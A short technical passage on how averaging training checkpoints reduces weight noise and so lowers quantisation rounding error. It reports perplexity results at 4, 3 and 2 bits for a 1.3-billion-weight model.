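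In their simplified model of quantisation, the rounding error for $b$ bits is proportional to

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2 + P\sigma^2R}{(2^b-1)^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the averaged network without its noise, $P$ is the number of weights, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of each weight in one checkpoint, and $R$ is the share of that variance left after averaging. Noise makes the weights larger on average, so the rounding steps have to cover a wider range. Going from 4 bits to 2 makes this error 25 times as large for the same weights. Removing noise then matters more than avoiding lag, which favours equal shares.

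Wang, Shen and colleagues compared their averaged checkpoints with two learning-rate decays for the 1.3-billion-weight model, under two common quantisation methods. The averaged checkpoints had lower mean perplexity over 4, 3 and 2 bits than either decay, and their advantage was largest at 2 bits.
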